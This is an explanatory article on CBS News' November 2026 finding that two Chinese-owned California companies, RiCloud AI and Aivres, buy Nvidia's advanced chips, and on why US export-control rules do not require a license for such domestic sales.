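# Chinese-Owned California Buyers of Nvidia AI Chips and the Limits of US Export Controls

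## What CBS News reported in November 2026

Nvidia, the California company that designs the leading chips for artificial intelligence, sells its most advanced models to at least two Chinese-owned companies in the state: RiCloud AI, a data center company in San Jose, and Aivres, which builds servers. Josh Boswell reported the sales on November 25, 2026 in CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). He also found that some of the chips had since been leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. US rules forbid exporting these chips to China without a government license, but a sale inside the United States is not an export, and the US government has accused neither company of wrongdoing.

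CBS's findings are mostly about who owns the companies that buy the chips. Ownership is easily confused with three separate questions: where the chips are, who uses them, and whether anyone broke a law. For example, a Chinese-owned company can run chips in Texas for American customers, and a Chinese company can use chips that an American-owned company runs in Malaysia.

### Chips, racks and rented computing power

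An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Nvidia's AI chips grew out of its graphics cards, and news stories still call them graphics processing units, or GPUs. The chips that matter most here are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Sending any of them to China requires a license.

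Serious AI work takes many chips at once. A server is a computer that holds several chips, usually eight. A rack such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips to work on one job. News stories switch between chips, servers and racks, so converting them to the same unit makes the figures easier to compare. Morales, who writes for the technology site Tom's Hardware, described a Chinese startup that rents computing power from an Indonesian company with 32 GB200 racks. At 72 chips per rack, that is 2,304 chips, which the press rounded to 2,300.

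The startup in that example never took possession of a chip. The owner of a data center keeps the machines, supplies the electricity and cooling, and sells access to customers, who send programs and data over the internet and get the results back the same way. People usually call this cloud computing, or remote access in debates about export controls. A company can also lease whole servers and rent out time on them, so the hardware's owner, the data center's operator and the final user may be separate companies in separate countries.

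Chinese AI developers have relied on this because capacity abroad lets them use computing power without importing the chips. Two weeks before the CBS story, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) described them hurrying to secure more because they feared Washington would restrict the practice, which it did that same month.

### BIS, the Entity List and Nvidia's partner ranks

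The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, which require a government license before certain goods or technology go to certain places, buyers or uses. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which journalists tend to call "the blacklist". It names organizations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a license, even if the destination country alone would not require one. According to Asia Times, BIS added Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023. Aivres, which was also called Inspur at the time and later changed its name, is not itself on the list.

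Both California companies belong to Nvidia's partner program for firms that build, sell or rent out its products. RiCloud AI is a "preferred" partner and Aivres an "elite" one, and most retellings of the CBS story dwell on these ranks. Nvidia's *BECOME A PARTNER* describes three levels, of which elite is the highest. Registered partners get training and sales tools, while preferred partners get special benefits for meeting goals in training, revenue and other areas.

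The benefits vary by the partner's type, level and field, according to Nvidia's brochure for the program. ITPro's *Nvidia bolsters Partner Network following 'exponential growth'* mentions a fixed rebate for some elite partners. Fusion Worldwide's *Exclusive NVIDIA Benefits Now Available to Fusion Customers in EMEA* (2025), an advertisement by a supplier that had just become an elite partner for computing products, promised customers lower prices and priority technical support. According to CBS, RiCloud AI's preferred status brought priority access to advanced chips, along with software and technical support.

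That is a commercial advantage at a time when the best chips are hard to get, but it is not a security clearance. The goals Nvidia sets for its preferred partners concern training and revenue, not ownership. Nvidia also admits Chinese companies to the program. The Wire China counted almost 1,000 partners on Nvidia's website, more than 120 of them in China.

### How CBS traced the owners

The Indian news agency ANI distributed a detailed account of the CBS investigation, which ChinaTechNews.com published as *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). According to that account, CBS drew on court records, dozens of corporate filings and an examination of Nvidia's corporate relationships since 2023. CBS also asked C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that searches public data for smuggling and sanctions violations, to review corporate filings and other ownership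 records.

Deutscher (2026), in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*, credits C4ADS with the whole analysis. ANI's account of who did what is more specific and probably more accurate. Both accounts describe one investigation rather than two independent ones. AIAIAI.FYI, a news digest that grades its stories, marked this one as resting on a single credible source in *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026).

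Filings are good evidence of who owns a company, but much weaker evidence of where a server is or who is logged in to it. RiCloud AI's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, so other reporters can check the ownership link. To find restricted Nvidia chips in China, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents for a New York Times investigation in 2024. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reported contracts under which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Such contracts tie chips to buyers inside China, while the findings on RiCloud AI and Aivres concern the buyer's owner and the buyer's next customer.

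### What the findings support, and what the headlines added

The two companies' ownership also differs somewhat. RiCloud AI is directly linked to Shenzhen. For Aivres, the ANI account in ChinaTechNews calls Inspur the parent, but PC Gamer, citing an earlier Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Inspur held one third of the company above Aivres in the ownership chain. A commentator quoted by Asia Times said Aivres was no longer a subsidiary. "Chinese-owned" may still be a fair description, depending on who holds the other two thirds, but it should not imply that Inspur, the company on the Entity List, owns Aivres outright.

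The evidence for the onward leases and sales is also mixed. For Aivres, CBS relied on trade records that the New York Times had analyzed two months earlier. According to those records, Aivres exported about $3 billion worth of Blackwell computers to Southeast Asia. The buyers were cloud companies with Chinese customers. For RiCloud AI, CBS focused on a Taiwan-based whisky importer that agreed to lease 300 servers. CBS also looked at Topmost, a company with reported links to a California businessman under indictment for smuggling chips. His case differs from those of Aivres and RiCloud AI because prosecutors allege a crime.

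CBS did not establish how many chips reached China through RiCloud AI or Aivres. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* (2026), the experts CBS consulted thought it hard to tell how many of Nvidia's sensitive chips reach China by any route, because their chains of custody are tangled. CBS did note, citing other recent reporting, that some Blackwell chips have ended up in Chinese hands. That phrase could cover a smuggled server in Shenzhen or one rented for a few months in Malaysia, and the law has treated those very differently.

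Some outlets went further than the evidence. Tom's Hardware extended the headline of Haslam's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (2026) with "companies used as workaround for government export controls". That wording claims that somebody used these companies to get around the rules, though not necessarily illegally. Ownership records cannot show that purpose. A Chinese group might buy a California data center business to evade controls, or because renting out AI chips has been very profitable.

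The Russian daily Kommersant made a different leap in the headline of its *CBS* (2026), which has China itself controlling two of Nvidia's American partners, while the article below attributes that control to Chinese companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which carried the ANI story, stayed closer to the findings. CBS deserves a little of the blame, because its own summary line moved from Chinese ownership to "potential access" for "the U.S. adversary" within one sentence. The word "potential" is accurate, but it is the first to be dropped in retellings.

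### Who answered

Nvidia did not respond when CBS asked what background checks it had made before giving RiCloud AI partner status, about ten weeks after the company was incorporated. The whisky importer, Agencia Comercial Spirits, did not respond to a request for comment either. Mishel Kondi, a senior analyst at C4ADS, called the findings "a wake-up call for accountability". Her view is not independent, because C4ADS had done part of the research. She wanted enforcement to be better funded and technology companies to work out where they are exposed.

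No one involved has been accused of wrongdoing. The ANI account in ChinaTechNews reports this for RiCloud AI and its parent Yuxing, AIAIAI.FYI reports the same for Aivres, and Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, adds that CBS did not accuse Nvidia. The absence of public allegations by the government does not establish that every later lease and sale complied with the rules.

The closest thing to an official reply came from Congress a week later. The House Select Committee on China heard from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 1 and its general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2. In the committee's press statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said he was surprised that Nvidia was "unable - or unwilling - to uncover basic facts about its customers" when news organizations with far fewer resources had done so. He urged Congress to pass export control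 legislation before the end of the year.

The complaint fits the CBS story well, but Moolenaar did not name RiCloud AI or Aivres. He was referring to companies linked to Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Justice Department is investigating. Moolenaar is also a firm critic of Nvidia, and in the statement he gives his reading of the two interviews without the transcripts.

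### Nvidia's $20 billion in sales to China

CBS also reported that Nvidia had nearly $20 billion in sales to China last year. This is ordinary revenue that Nvidia declares in its annual report, not the value of chips that evaded export controls. edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces the table, which lists $19.7 billion from China, including Hong Kong, in the fiscal year that ended on January 25, 2026, down from $25.0 billion the year before. The $19.7 billion was about 9 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $215.9 billion.

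Nvidia can sell graphics cards for personal computers in China without a special license, and CBS reported that the same is true of lower-powered server chips. But in the spring of 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20, a server chip Nvidia had weakened to fit the rules for China. The government granted some H20 licenses that August, and sales under them brought Nvidia only about $60 million.

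In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. These sales follow a separate procedure, according to a November 12 letter from Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees of Congress (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia pays a 25 percent tariff on them and they undergo a security review, and then to China under an export license. Wyden and Neal oppose the scheme, which they consider an unconstitutional export tax. The $19.7 billion includes no money from it, because the first H200 license dates from February 2026, after the fiscal year had closed. When Nvidia reported its second-quarter results later in 2026, it gave a revenue forecast that assumed no sales of data center computing products to China.

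During the fiscal year, Nvidia also stopped sorting revenue by shipping destination and began sorting it by where the direct customer is headquartered. The company thinks this method represents its business better, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). According to a note to the table, the end customer and the shipping location may be somewhere else. If a Shenzhen company buys servers directly from Nvidia for a data center in Malaysia, the sale counts as Chinese, but the same purchase by RiCloud AI counts as American because Nvidia's filings, as Faisal relays, treat RiCloud AI as a domestic customer. The value of Nvidia hardware in China could therefore be above or below $19.7 billion. Any purchases that RiCloud AI made in that fiscal year would be included in the $149.6 billion that Nvidia reported for the United States.

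## Why a sale inside California needs no export license

Nvidia, or a company that builds servers around its chips, can deliver a machine to a customer in San Jose without an export license, whoever owns the customer. For hardware, the license requirements in BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A delivery in San Jose is none of these, so BIS's tests of a buyer's ties to China don't apply.

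### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, according to the definition reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14 Reexport*. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

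Sending a server from California to Malaysia is an export. If its owner later moves it to Thailand, that is a reexport, and if it stays in its Malaysian data center but a different company takes it over, that is an in-country transfer. A server that a California company buys and installs in California fits none of these definitions. BIS confirms this in *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, which lists moving items between US states and territories.

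The server is still within BIS's jurisdiction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says that everything located in the United States is "subject to the EAR", as is every item of US origin anywhere in the world. But it also says that being subject to the EAR is not the same as needing a license. BIS requires a license only for some of the things that may later happen to the chip.

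Two parts of the definition of export do not require anything to cross a border. One is the "deemed export", which means giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, for example by showing a Chinese engineer in San Jose how to make a chip. Giving that person finished hardware is not a deemed export. Even for technology and software, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, which sets the license requirements for AI chips, exempts deemed exports from those requirements.

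The other part concerns spacecraft. If someone in the United States transfers ownership or control of a satellite to a person in another country, or to a foreign national, that can be an export even if the satellite doesn't move. So BIS already treats a change of owner as an export for one product, but it has not done so for AI chips. Even the satellite clause might not cover a subsidiary incorporated in the United States.

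### Where the goods go, and where the buyer's parent is

When a server does leave the United States, whether it needs a license depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. For export control purposes, China includes Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), while the rules list Macau separately. A Blackwell server bound for Shenzhen therefore needs a license. It still needs one if it is shipped through Malaysia, because an export that passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the final destination.

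BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. With a test based only on destination, a Chinese company could still order the same servers for a data center in Malaysia. In October 2023, BIS added the headquarters test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective November 17. A buyer now counted as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. In April 2024, BIS published corrections under the same title that added similar wording to the limits on license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying for a license.

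The headquarters test applies only when the goods go abroad. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the requirement covers "all destinations outside the United States", so the test is described slightly too broadly when people summarize it, as they often do, as applying "wherever the goods are delivered". A San Jose company with a parent in Shenzhen is the kind of buyer the test describes, but it can take delivery of a Blackwell server in California without a license. It needs a license to ship the same server to its own office in Kuala Lumpur.

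BIS would probably deny the license. Its rule of January 15, 2026, set a "presumption of denial" for exports to companies whose parent is headquartered in China, even if the end user is located elsewhere. An applicant has to overcome that presumption, so a license requirement for these buyers comes close to a ban.

### The Entity List and subsidiaries with other names

The headquarters test covers all Chinese companies but only certain goods. The Entity List covers only the organizations on it, but for many of them it applies to everything subject to the EAR. A seller needs a license when a listed organization is the purchaser, forwarding agent, recipient or end user in an export, reexport or in-country transfer.

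According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025), Entity List restrictions do not automatically apply to subsidiaries, parents or sister companies that are legally distinct from the listed company, but they do apply to its branches and operating divisions, because those are the same legal entity.

A listing covers a company's branches, even those that trade under a different name, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, even those that keep the parent's name. Aivres could therefore keep exporting after BIS listed Inspur in 2023. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes this gap as a loophole in the list.

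A listed company's subsidiary can buy servers for its own business, but BIS considers it a likely violation if the subsidiary, or even an unrelated company, acts as an agent or shell to obtain what the listed company could not buy itself. The purchase order may be identical in both cases.

The Entity List restricts even less inside the United States. It contains no US persons. BIS also says that when someone who works for or represents a listed organization comes to the United States, selling that person a physical product here is not prohibited.

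The license requirement arises when the goods leave the country. So the sale itself would need no license, even if the buyer's parent were on the list and sent its own staff to San Jose to sign for the server.

### The ownership test, suspended until January 2027

BIS came to think its treatment of subsidiaries was too easy to exploit. In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), it explained that listed companies could get around their listing by setting up new foreign companies, which BIS then had to list through further rules. From September 29, 2025, any foreign company at least half owned by listed organizations would automatically count as listed. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

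The rule adds together stakes held by different listed owners. In an example from a guide by Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, one listed company owns 35 percent of a business and another owns 15 percent. Together they own half of the business, so it counts as listed. If that business owns half of a fourth company, the fourth company also counts as listed, even though the original two owners indirectly hold only a quarter of it.

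The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as a result of trade talks with China. Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing. The ownership test was therefore not in force when CBS published its story, and its return seems to depend more on trade diplomacy than on what reporters find in corporate filings.

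The rule's return would not affect a sale in San Jose. The rule covers foreign affiliates and, according to Kharon's guide, does not apply to US-based companies, even those majority-owned by listed foreign organizations.

Abroad, the ownership test would also add less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese company's overseas subsidiaries, whether or not the parent is listed. The ownership test could still matter for joint ventures in which a listed company holds exactly half and the ultimate parent is unclear. BIS's guidance on the headquarters test gives no ownership percentage that makes a company the ultimate parent.

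### What the seller knows

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR still applies to a seller who delivers within the United States. It forbids dealing in goods while knowing that someone has violated, or is about to violate, export rules involving them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, calls the prohibition a catchall and notes that "reason to know" is enough.

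According to the Entity List FAQs, if a seller inside the United States knew at the time of the sale that a listed organization's representative meant to take the goods abroad without the necessary license, the seller may have broken the law too. The same reasoning would apply if Nvidia delivered a server in San Jose knowing that the buyer planned to smuggle it to Shenzhen.

But knowing about a later shipment creates liability only if that shipment is unlawful. A seller can know that a customer will send its servers to Malaysia and not be liable if the shipment needs no license. The knowledge test therefore depends on the other tests. When BIS stopped enforcing some of its chip rules in 2025, it became harder to say what knowledge could make a seller liable.

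A "red flag," in BIS's terms, is a warning sign that a seller must look into before going ahead. One example is a buyer that shares an address with a listed company. The seller must then verify that the buyer is not the listed company and does not intend to pass the goods on to it. Another red flag is a name or address that nearly matches a listed company's. In one of BIS's hypothetical examples, an office at 123 Queens Street East in Hong Kong should count as the same place as one at 123 Queens Road East.

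BIS's affiliates rule also made a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or overlapping board members, a red flag. A seller who knew that a listed company owned part of a foreign buyer, but not how much, would have to find out, apply for a license or find a license exception that applied. The whole rule is on hold, but BIS still encourages extra checks whenever goods are going to a listed company's affiliate.

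A red flag is a reason to ask questions, and a seller who gets credible answers can complete the sale. The red flags in the FAQs concern links to organizations or addresses on government lists, and they do not include having a parent company in Shenzhen that is not on those lists.

The exporter bears more legal risk than the domestic seller. BIS notes in the affiliates rule that exporters can face strict liability, so they can be liable for an unlicensed export even if they did not know it needed a license. A company that sells only inside the United States is at risk for what it knew or had reason to know. When a California customer exports the chips, most of the legal risk moves to that customer, and the original seller has less reason to find out who gets them next.

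### How overseas subsidiaries came to buy Blackwell servers

Between May 2025 and May 2026, many people thought the headquarters test no longer applied because of where BIS had put it, although nobody had repealed it.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with terms that varied by country. As part of the rule, BIS moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from a separate paragraph into the new worldwide requirement. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

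In June 2026, however, the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still showed a license requirement for exporting these chips "to or within any destination worldwide". Read literally, that covered a server bound for Paris, but BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement. The paragraph did not mention companies headquartered in China separately because it already covered everyone. One could conclude that the older requirement for those companies still applied because it predated the paragraph, or that it no longer applied because it was now part of the paragraph.

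According to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, under the second reading companies such as Alibaba could use subsidiaries in most countries outside China to buy Blackwell servers, and could have AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that produces most of the world's advanced chips. The article does not document a particular purchase by Alibaba.

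BIS responded on May 31, 2026, with one page of guidance. It said exporters had asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese companies' units abroad, and it answered yes. BIS argued that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered the headquarters requirement, because the requirement predated the rule. According to Quartz (2026), a BIS spokesperson told reporters that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023".

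Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance a little differently than BIS does, as closing an ambiguity that the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule had created. I find that more convincing than BIS's version, at least as history.

 

Exporters would have had little need to ask about the requirement if it had always been clear. The legal argument is stronger than the historical one, because a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. On June 2, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced American chips reach Chinese companies through outdated export rules.

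Under the guidance, genuine data center operators who otherwise follow the rules may, "until further notice", go on using, storing and servicing chips that had already shipped. This matters because servicing a machine while knowing that someone exported it illegally can itself be a violation. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* takes the passage to cover data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. BIS also reminded companies how to report their own violations voluntarily, which suggests that it had not ruled out treating some of the earlier shipments as illegal.

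Nobody has published a reliable count of those shipments. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relays a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips. Even 200,000 chips would fill 25,000 eight-chip servers. The site also suggests that the loophole could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but Malaysia is a data center hub with customers from many countries, so the total doesn't show how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries. It is safer to conclude, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* does, that the number exported that year is unclear.

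### One server, four buyers

In a hypothetical example, a server with eight Blackwell chips is in a California warehouse. The buyer could be a company in Shenzhen, its subsidiary in Malaysia or its subsidiary in San Jose. The San Jose subsidiary might keep the server or ship it to an unrelated Malaysian company. The Shenzhen company is not on the Entity List, and everyone is honest about where the server is going.

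| Buyer and delivery | Deciding test | License needed, May 2025 to May 2026? | After May 31, 2026? | Since November 19, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen parent, delivered to Shenzhen | Destination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary, delivered to Malaysia | Headquarters | Disputed; BIS's answer is yes | Yes | Yes |
| California subsidiary, kept in San Jose | None, as there is no export | No | No | No |
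| California subsidiary, shipped to an unrelated Malaysian company | Destination | Not in practice | Not in practice | Yes |

The May 2026 guidance settled the question only for the Malaysian subsidiary, which needs a license. That buyer had also clearly needed one before January 2025, so the guidance restored the earlier position after about a year of doubt.

The sale to the San Jose subsidiary, which keeps the server, did not need an export license at any point. It still would not need one if the government added the parent to the Entity List or brought back the ownership test. The seller would have a legal problem only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the subsidiary planned an illegal export.

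The last case involves two transactions. The sale to the San Jose subsidiary is domestic and needs no license. The subsidiary is then the exporter and has to check the destination and the recipient. The headquarters test concerns the company the server is for, so an unrelated Malaysian buyer does not fail it just because the exporter has a Chinese parent. A lease would be harder to classify, because the San Jose company would still own the server in Malaysia, and the May guidance does not mention leases.

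The worldwide requirement technically covered this shipment, but BIS was not enforcing it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced a license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. The requirement excludes companies that are headquartered in the United States or have a parent there, if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The unrelated Malaysian buyer does not qualify. If it wanted to rent the server's computing power to a customer in Shanghai, it would also have to consider the rule's new controls on remote access.

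All four answers assume that the parties are honest. If the "unrelated" company were a front for the Shenzhen parent, the headquarters test would apply. If it planned to send the server on to Shenzhen, the license requirement for China would apply.

### Should the owner's nationality decide?

Treating the second and third buyers differently is hard to defend if the aim is to keep computing power away from Chinese companies. Both have the same parent and would have the same machine. Whoever possesses a server decides who can log in to it, and engineers in Shenzhen can use one in San Jose about as easily as one in Malaysia. BIS already accepts this reasoning for the subsidiary abroad, which it treats as equivalent to its parent. A subsidiary in California can also export the server later, when the original seller is no longer involved.

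Unlike a server in Malaysia, a server in San Jose is one that American investigators can inspect and, with a court's permission, seize. They can also demand the owner's records. The buyer may also be an ordinary business with American customers. Refusing to sell to it because of who owns it would restrict trade inside the United States, a much bigger step than controlling exports.

BIS might not have the power to require a license for a domestic sale. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main legal basis, authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's rules on satellites show that it can define an export without anything moving, but stretching the definition to cover a sale between two companies in California would invite a lawsuit. Congress would have clearer authority to write such a rule.

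Any ownership rule also needs a threshold. A 50 percent threshold would miss a company that is one-third owned by a listed company, which is the stake Inspur reportedly held in Aivres's parent company. A lower threshold would catch more such companies, but also many in which the Chinese investor has little say. BIS asked for comments on whether 50 percent was too high. Its rule also counts only ownership, so it would not automatically restrict a company that a listed organization controls by other means.

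Tracing owners costs money too. BIS acknowledged that it takes more time than checking a name against a list, especially when companies are privately held and little information is public. Thomson Reuters reported BIS's estimate that a one-year suspension would mean about 245 fewer license applications, but that reflects only a small part of the cost, because sellers have to investigate many buyers to find the few that need a license. Some sellers will also turn down customers whose ownership they cannot establish.

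Chinese ownership is better treated as a reason to ask questions before a domestic sale. A seller could ask the San Jose subsidiary where it will install the servers and whether it plans to lease or resell them, then check later that they are still there. This would cost less than tracing every shareholder and would let a legitimate data center operate. It would also make it much harder for the seller to claim ignorance if the servers turned up abroad.

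## RiCloud AI and its lease to a whisky importer

RiCloud AI Inc. is a real example of the hypothetical San Jose company with a parent in Shenzhen. Nobody needs an export license to sell it Blackwell chips in California, so the export rules matter only when it passes the chips on. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a whisky importer in Taiwan, for $120 million. The lease is worth many times the annual revenue of either the importer or RiCloud AI's parent, and the same man appears to chair both companies.

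### Two companies called RiCloud

The parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, has owned a California company called RiCloud Corp. since at least 2022, but that company is not the one that became Nvidia's partner. In February 2022, Yuxing InfoTech told the Hong Kong exchange that RiCloud Corp., "an indirect wholly-owned subsidiary", had received permission to occupy a new data center in the United States. Its *2025 Annual Report* still lists RiCloud Corp. as wholly owned and gives the data center's address as 6580 Via Del Oro, San Jose.

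The annual report's list of subsidiaries leaves out the newer company, RiCloud AI Inc. The omission isn't suspicious in itself, because the list covers only subsidiaries with a major effect on the group's accounts, and RiCloud AI was about three months old when the year ended. But the list confirms only that Yuxing owns RiCloud Corp. The evidence that it also owns RiCloud AI comes from corporate records that CBS News and the nonprofit C4ADS examined. The shared name makes the link plausible. ANI's account of the investigation, *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips*, adds that Yuxing's chief executive heads a related RiCloud company in California.

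CBS puts Yuxing's headquarters in Shenzhen. The company is registered in Bermuda, and its annual report lists offices in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Beijing and Zhongshan, with Hong Kong first. Yuxing counts as Chinese under the headquarters test whether its headquarters is in Shenzhen or Hong Kong, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and a Bermuda registration is not a headquarters.

No shareholder owns half of Yuxing. The largest, Unicorn Resources, has 29.8 percent. Chief executive Cong Yu owns 55 percent of Unicorn, and the investor Zhu Weisha owns the rest. Cong therefore controls Unicorn's whole stake in Yuxing, though his own economic share of Yuxing is about 16 percent. Honbridge Holdings, a Hong Kong-listed company linked to Li Shufu, the founder of the carmaker Geely, owns another 14 percent. Chairman Li Qiang's stake, which matters for the whisky lease, is only 0.19 percent.

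### A parent with little cash

Yuxing is an unlikely parent for a company that deals in Blackwell servers. It has a little over 70 employees, and two thirds of its 2025 revenue came from television set-top boxes, a business in steep decline. It also trades cryptocurrency, rents out factories and funds research on an mRNA database for traditional Chinese medicine. Its revenue fell 64 percent in 2025 to HK$68.8 million (about $8.8 million at the exchange rate Yuxing uses for its property deal), and its loss was almost as large. It had about $4.6 million in cash at the end of the year.

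The San Jose data center is Yuxing's most valuable asset, making up 45 percent of the group's total assets, and Yuxing has been trying to sell it for more than three years. In May 2023 it announced a conditional sale for $110 million in *Very Substantial Disposal Relating to Disposal of Land and Property*. The buyer rented the building while the two sides worked toward completion, and they repeatedly extended the deadline. From February 2025 the buyer could defer its rent, and would owe none of the deferred amount if the sale fell through, which it did in March 2026.

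Another company rented the group's San Jose data center for roughly the first five months of RiCloud AI's existence. RiCloud AI may have had space elsewhere, or it may not have had many servers yet. The building has been available since March, but Yuxing InfoTech told shareholders that its priority was still to sell it. Yuxing also reported no plans for material investments as of December 31, 2025. These facts make it seem unlikely that the group was preparing to buy 300 of Nvidia's newest servers.

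One explanation is that someone else is paying for the machines. RiCloud AI could borrow against the lease, take a large deposit from its customer or bring in outside investors. These are ordinary ways to finance equipment, but they would give a lender or investor a say in what happens to the machines. The ownership chain from San Jose to Shenzhen would then not fully show who controls them.

### Cong's degree and Li's old job

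Most news stories repeat two biographical details, Cong's military education and Li's time at a data center company that lost the Australian government's trust.

Cong (his surname, although ANI calls him Yu) is 56 and has been chief executive since March 2021. Yuxing's annual report discloses that he has an undergraduate degree from the People's Liberation Army (Navy) Command College, where he studied national defense mobilization and national defense education. Mobilization means preparing civilian industry, transport and people to support a war, so it is more relevant to a data center business than a subject like naval navigation. The degree shows that a Chinese military institution trained him, but not that he served as an officer or that the military has any say in Yuxing today. His biography in the report mentions no military post, and his other directorships are in private equity, pharmaceuticals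 and Chinese medicine.

Li is 57 and has an MBA from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He joined Yuxing's board in 2016 and became its sole chairman in March 2017. According to the ANI account, he was also once chairman of Global Switch, which Australia's Department of Defense dropped as a data center provider in June 2024 over national security concerns. The account does not date his time there, so he may have left long before Australia acted, and the concerns may have been about the company's owners rather than its chairman. His experience running a much larger data center company is more relevant to RiCloud AI's business, and it gives a whisky importer that wants to enter the industry an obvious reason to hire him.

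A seller who knew about either man's past would have good reason to ask more questions before a sale. But no one can tell from that past where a server is or who is using it, and a degree or former job doesn't make a sale in San Jose illegal.

### How Nvidia came to rank a ten-week-old company

RiCloud AI had joined Nvidia's partner program by December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, which puts the incorporation in late September or early October. It later became a preferred cloud partner, a rank that brings priority access to chips. Some accounts combine the two steps, but the ten weeks refer only to joining the program.

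TechIntelPro's *GIBO & Ricloud AI Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Cloud in Southeast Asia* (2025) reproduces a press release containing the best available description of what Nvidia certifies in a cloud partner. According to the release's closing notes, cloud partners build their data centers to Nvidia's validated designs, which cover networking, storage and software as well as chips. The notes also promise customers "enterprise reliability, security, and compliance". Compliance here most naturally means that a bank or a hospital can keep its data in these data centers without breaking its own rules. The description does not mention the partner's shareholders or its plans for reselling hardware.

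At ten weeks old, RiCloud AI can't have had much of a record in training or revenue, the areas in which Nvidia sets goals for preferred partners. Nvidia may have counted RiCloud Corp.'s experience or relied on RiCloud AI's plans. It may also have required little of companies when they joined and done its more serious checks before the promotion. Nvidia did not clarify this when CBS News asked.

Anyone who searched for RiCloud Corp. could have quickly found the Chinese connection, because the name had appeared in the exchange filings of its parent, Yuxing, since at least 2022. Either Nvidia did not look, or it looked and decided that the ownership was acceptable, which would be a defensible commercial decision because the sale was legal.

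There are similar doubts about other Nvidia partners. Nvidia also quickly approved Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company now under investigation. Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* that another cloud partner, the Chinese company Sharetronic, obtained 300 servers containing banned AI chips, worth $92 million, but cautions that this does not definitively prove that Sharetronic broke US export rules. At a minimum, outsiders can infer little from a company's place in Nvidia's program about where its chips come from or where they go.

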